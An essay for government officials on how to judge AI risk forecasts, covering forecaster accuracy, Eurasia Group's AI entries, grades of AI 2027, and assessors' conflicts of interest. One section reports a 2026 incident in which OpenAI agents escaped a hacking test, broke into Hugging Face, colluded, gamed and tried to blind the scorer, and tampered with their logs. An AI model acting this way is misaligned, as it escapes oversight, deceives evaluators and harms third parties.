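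Forecasters can become more accurate. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered a tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, and did far better than the agency had thought possible. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock attributes this to choosing good forecasters, letting them interact, training them, and combining their answers with an "extremizing" algorithm. The algorithm moves the group's average closer to 0 or 100 percent, because each person usually has only part of the relevant information, which tends to leave the average too close to 50 percent. Applying it to Belmark's 2 percent would push the estimate towards zero, which would be unwise without evidence that the algorithm works for such rare events.

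Most AI assessments extend further into the future than a tournament does. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. It is unclear whether AI is more like nuclear proliferation or border change. Specialists may have an advantage while frontier AI depends on huge data centres that take years to build, but they may lose it if somebody finds a much cheaper method.

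Customers may not care much about accuracy. The economist Robin Hanson argues in Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011) that most people are not interested in whether predictions are accurate. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reply in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that their critics' arguments are reasonable and testable, and describe forecasting tournaments as threatening to elites and enticing to their challengers. A scored contest could damage a famous firm's reputation and build a newcomer's, which may explain why the best-known lists of risks contain so few probabilities.

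### Three AI entries from Eurasia Group

Eurasia Group's *The Top Risks of 2025* (2025) presents its list as a forecast of the political risks most likely to play out during the year. Bremmer (2024), in *10 biggest world threats of 2024, ranked*, described the 2024 list more modestly, as a roadmap to help people see what matters. Readers can fairly judge the firm on its forecasts, but only over the year each one covers, and a risk that causes no harm may still have deserved a warning.

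| Year and rank | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, fourth | OpenAI will release GPT-5 this year | Wrong; it came in August 2025 |
| 2024, fourth | AI will sow political chaos on an unprecedented scale | Overstated |
| 2024, fourth | Regulation will fall behind the technology | Broadly right |
| 2025, eighth | Most governments will choose lighter regulation | Right about Washington |
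| 2025, eighth | Risks and collateral damage will multiply | Nobody can score it |
| 2026, eighth | AI companies will adopt business models that threaten stability | Too early to judge |
| 2026, eighth | Mass job losses are not imminent | Right so far |

Eurasia Group's *Ungoverned AI*, the 2024 entry, is the most specific of the three, and so the easiest to fault. It forecast that AI capabilities would double roughly every six months but gave no measure of capability. It also considered AI-driven disinformation the most likely cause of a crisis in global democracy. GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* found that AI had distorted politics in places such as Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, but that the technology was still at an early stage and greater disruptions lay ahead. The entry had allowed for this outcome by stating that AI "may or may not" disrupt markets or geopolitics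 that year, but sooner or later would, a claim that no event could contradict.

In one of its less noticed claims, Eurasia Group predicted that leaders would lose interest in governing AI until a major crisis forced them back to it. The prediction has held up well. The US–China dialogue and the White House accord both followed alarming AI events in 2026, although by then the forecast was two years old.

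GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* calls the AI entry the hardest of the ten to evaluate, because so much AI development happens out of view, and says it "may have been a bit early". The review cites China's success in getting Washington to allow chip exports and the Communist Party's ability to manage AI's effects on its politics. Neither has much to do with the entry's main claim, that governments would regulate lightly and cooperate little, and the review may have been too harsh on that claim. Another part of the forecast did worse. GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer explains the 10 Top Risks of 2025* predicted meaningful constraints only when developers ran short of data, compute, energy or money, but by August 2026 the US government was holding back frontier models, which was a political constraint.

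Self-reviews also leave room for interpretation. GZERO Media's written review calls the forecast of a breakdown between the United States and China the least accurate of 2025. In his own video, GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025), Bremmer says that the headline calls proved strong and that relations did break down sharply, "but far more briefly than expected". Both descriptions fit the same events. If the firm had given a probability that, say, trade between the two countries would fall by a fifth, readers could score the forecast without having to choose between the two descriptions.

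### What 2026 brought instead

The 2026 entry, "AI eats its users", was about harm to consumers. Bremmer and Kupchan expected companies to run advertisements, harvest data, and use erotica to keep users hooked. A company's choice of business model is fairly easy to check, but the predicted damage to thinking and democracy is not.

The entry did not mention hacking or AI agents escaping control, the AI events that turned out to alarm governments most. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Frederick Kempe, who runs the Atlantic Council, thought the model was a more consequential geopolitical warning than the war with Iran. A senior US official had told him that OpenAI and Google were not far behind.

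In July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems so hard that its designers suspected some were impossible. Without orders from anyone, the AI agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

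*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what OpenAI and outside investigators found. The agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged 70,000 messages. They soon found how to produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that they could keep it from detecting this, and they also tampered with the logs of their own actions. One agent found login details for Hugging Face and designed a malicious dataset that made the company's server share unrelated files. Within hours hundreds of agents were using this method, and about 700 eventually joined the attack.

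The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. A government under such an attack might easily have spent that week blaming a hostile state. RAND's Robot Insurgency game had put its players in a similar position in 2025, so at least one assessor had anticipated this kind of confusion. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

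In fairness, Eurasia Group published its list three months before Mythos and wrote it for people who run businesses. Bremmer's worries also went beyond the entry. At Davos in January, he warned of an "AI Cuban missile crisis type moment" when discussing relations between the United States and China, according to GZERO Media's *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?* But Eurasia Group told readers in the entry that the threat was "not superhuman machines", and a hospital or bank that used it to set the year's priorities would have prepared for the wrong problem.

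Bremmer's emphasis changed after the summer. In *The AI risks being ignored*, Bremmer (2026) argued that the most publicised AI risks may not deserve the most concern. GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026) says the bigger danger is AI that makes it easier for people to trigger a catastrophe they cannot control. The change was a sensible response to new evidence, but the firm's next review should count the omission of cyberattacks as a miss.

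Other parts of his view have stayed the same. "It's not AI that's going to blow us up," he says in GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it*, where he holds governments and companies responsible. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this view. People chose the impossible problems, gave the agents a lot of time to work on them and ran them without the usual safeguards, but no person decided to attack anyone.

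### How *AI 2027* has held up

The AI Futures Project filled its scenario *AI 2027* with numbers, which makes it much easier to check. In February 2026, two of the writers graded its predictions for 2025 in the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated a "pace of progress", where 100 percent means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 50 percent means half as fast. They did not use Brier scores, because a scenario has no probabilities.

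The overall result was about 65 percent. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put the leading American developer three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders estimated that the real lead was no more than two months. They judged most of the events it described to be on schedule.

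The 65 percent figure depends on how the graders combined their results. They averaged by category, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75 percent, and using their median would have given 84 percent. The graders preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which they consider less central to AI progress. That choice is reasonable, but the graders were assessing their own work.

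They also disclosed that they had drawn one graph of AI's progress at long programming tasks incorrectly. Actual progress was 66 percent as fast as the graph showed, but 104 percent as fast as their model implied. A comment from the AI Futures Project suggests that the grade for AI's contribution to speeding up research may be too harsh. The writers had since lowered their estimate of where AI stood in early 2025, so the scenario lost marks for its starting point as well as its speed.

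Outsiders have started to check AI forecasts too. The *AI 2027 tracker*, whose author has no connection with the AI Futures Project, lists the evidence for and against each prediction on a separate page. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and the author approves each change to a prediction's status. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It leaves his prediction of AGI by 2027 open because the deadline has not passed, which is right even when opinion has moved strongly one way.

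At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the jump from AI that fully automates programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. By November the AI Futures Project had reversed its view and announced that this "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027. A ministry that had treated the risk as less urgent in February would have had to reconsider within nine months. Neither grade shows whether the scenario's most important prediction is right, because 2027 has not begun.

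### Money, access and secrecy

An assessor with conflicts of interest can still be right, so an official needs to look for signs that an interest has affected the work.

Bremmer's remarks at Davos, and his later one about AI not blowing people up, come from a series that GZERO Media presents in partnership with Microsoft, which has invested heavily in AI. There is little evidence that the partnership has softened his firm's analysis. In the month of his Davos appearance, Eurasia Group accused leading AI companies of being about to exploit their users. GZERO Media discloses the partnership beside the videos, so viewers can take it into account. The World Economic Forum makes a similar disclosure in its 2026 risk report, stating that it alone produced the report and thanking Marsh and Zurich, insurance firms that profit from concern about risk and were its partners on earlier editions.

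Disclosure is not enough when an assessor stands to profit directly from its own advice. For example, the company that hopes to sell Belmark a full backup should not run the one-day test Belmark will use to decide whether to buy it.

Foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the open research. RAND discloses that its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI relies on operating income and philanthropic gifts. It publishes a list of funders and states that they have no influence over findings or recommendations. RAND's researchers have proposed different responses to the AGI race, including strict export controls, resilience and mutual restraint, which suggests that donors do not dictate the conclusions. But donors can still shape the field by paying for research on some dangers and not on others. The best protection is to look for work on the same question that has a different source of funding,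 and to note which questions have no such work.

AI developers present a harder problem because they are often both the subject of an assessment and its main source. OpenAI's report on the July attack, for example, left out the prompt that researchers had given the agents, which might have shown whether the instructions encouraged them to win by any means. It also contained no code, unlike the account that Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier. OpenAI limited the outside investigation as well. Forlini gives the period investigated as 7 to 13 July, while SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the activity that led to the breach began.

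These gaps are real, but OpenAI also admitted that it had failed to notice the breach for a week, and the outside investigators had unusually good access. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits. Their work corrected a common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The investigation would have been even more independent if they had chosen the period themselves.

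Secrecy makes all of these problems harder to detect. Suppose a consultancy gives its clients 40 yes-or-no forecasts that are no better than coin tosses. About 20 will come true, and the firm can mention only those to its next client. Outsiders cannot tell whether a particular firm does this, because the failed forecasts stay confidential. A firm could reassure its customers by depositing dated forecasts with an auditor, who would publish only the average score. Belmark could ask its national audit office to keep and grade its forecasters' answers, so that the officials who chose the forecasters would not also judge their accuracy.

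Assessors may also benefit from alarming or reassuring their readers. A consultancy that sells help with crises benefits when clients are worried. An AI developer that wants to avoid regulation has reason to play down the risks, but it may also gain from exaggerating how powerful its product is.

There is some evidence that Eurasia Group's lists overstate risks. In its review of 2025, GZERO Media found that events had been milder than forecast for at least four of the ten risks, including Trump's economic policies and relations between the United States and Mexico. This could happen even if every analyst were honest, because a "top ten" list selects the highest estimates. Suppose that 50 risks each deserve 5 points out of 10, and that analysts' estimates vary around that score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The ten highest estimates would average nearly 8. However, the same firm understated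 AI's security risks in 2026, so an official cannot correct its lists simply by assuming that every risk will turn out milder than forecast.

Tetlock and colleagues propose adversarial collaboration as a remedy, in which rival schools agree in advance on what would settle their dispute and stake their reputations on the result. Belmark could ask the forecaster who said 15 percent and the one who said 0.5 percent to name five events in the next year that they expect to disagree about. The minister could then check their forecasts of those events well before anyone knew whether a cut-off was coming.

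### A checklist for officials

1. What event, by what date, would show that the assessment was wrong?
2. Does it give probabilities, and how did the assessor's earlier forecasts on similar questions score?
3. Who graded those forecasts, and did they include all of them?
4. Who paid for the work, and does the assessor sell what it recommends?
5. Which important facts come only from a company that the assessment is about?
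6. Has anyone independent seen the evidence, and who decided what they could see?
7. Would the assessor gain more from alarming readers or from reassuring them?
8. What has happened since publication, and has the assessor revised its view?
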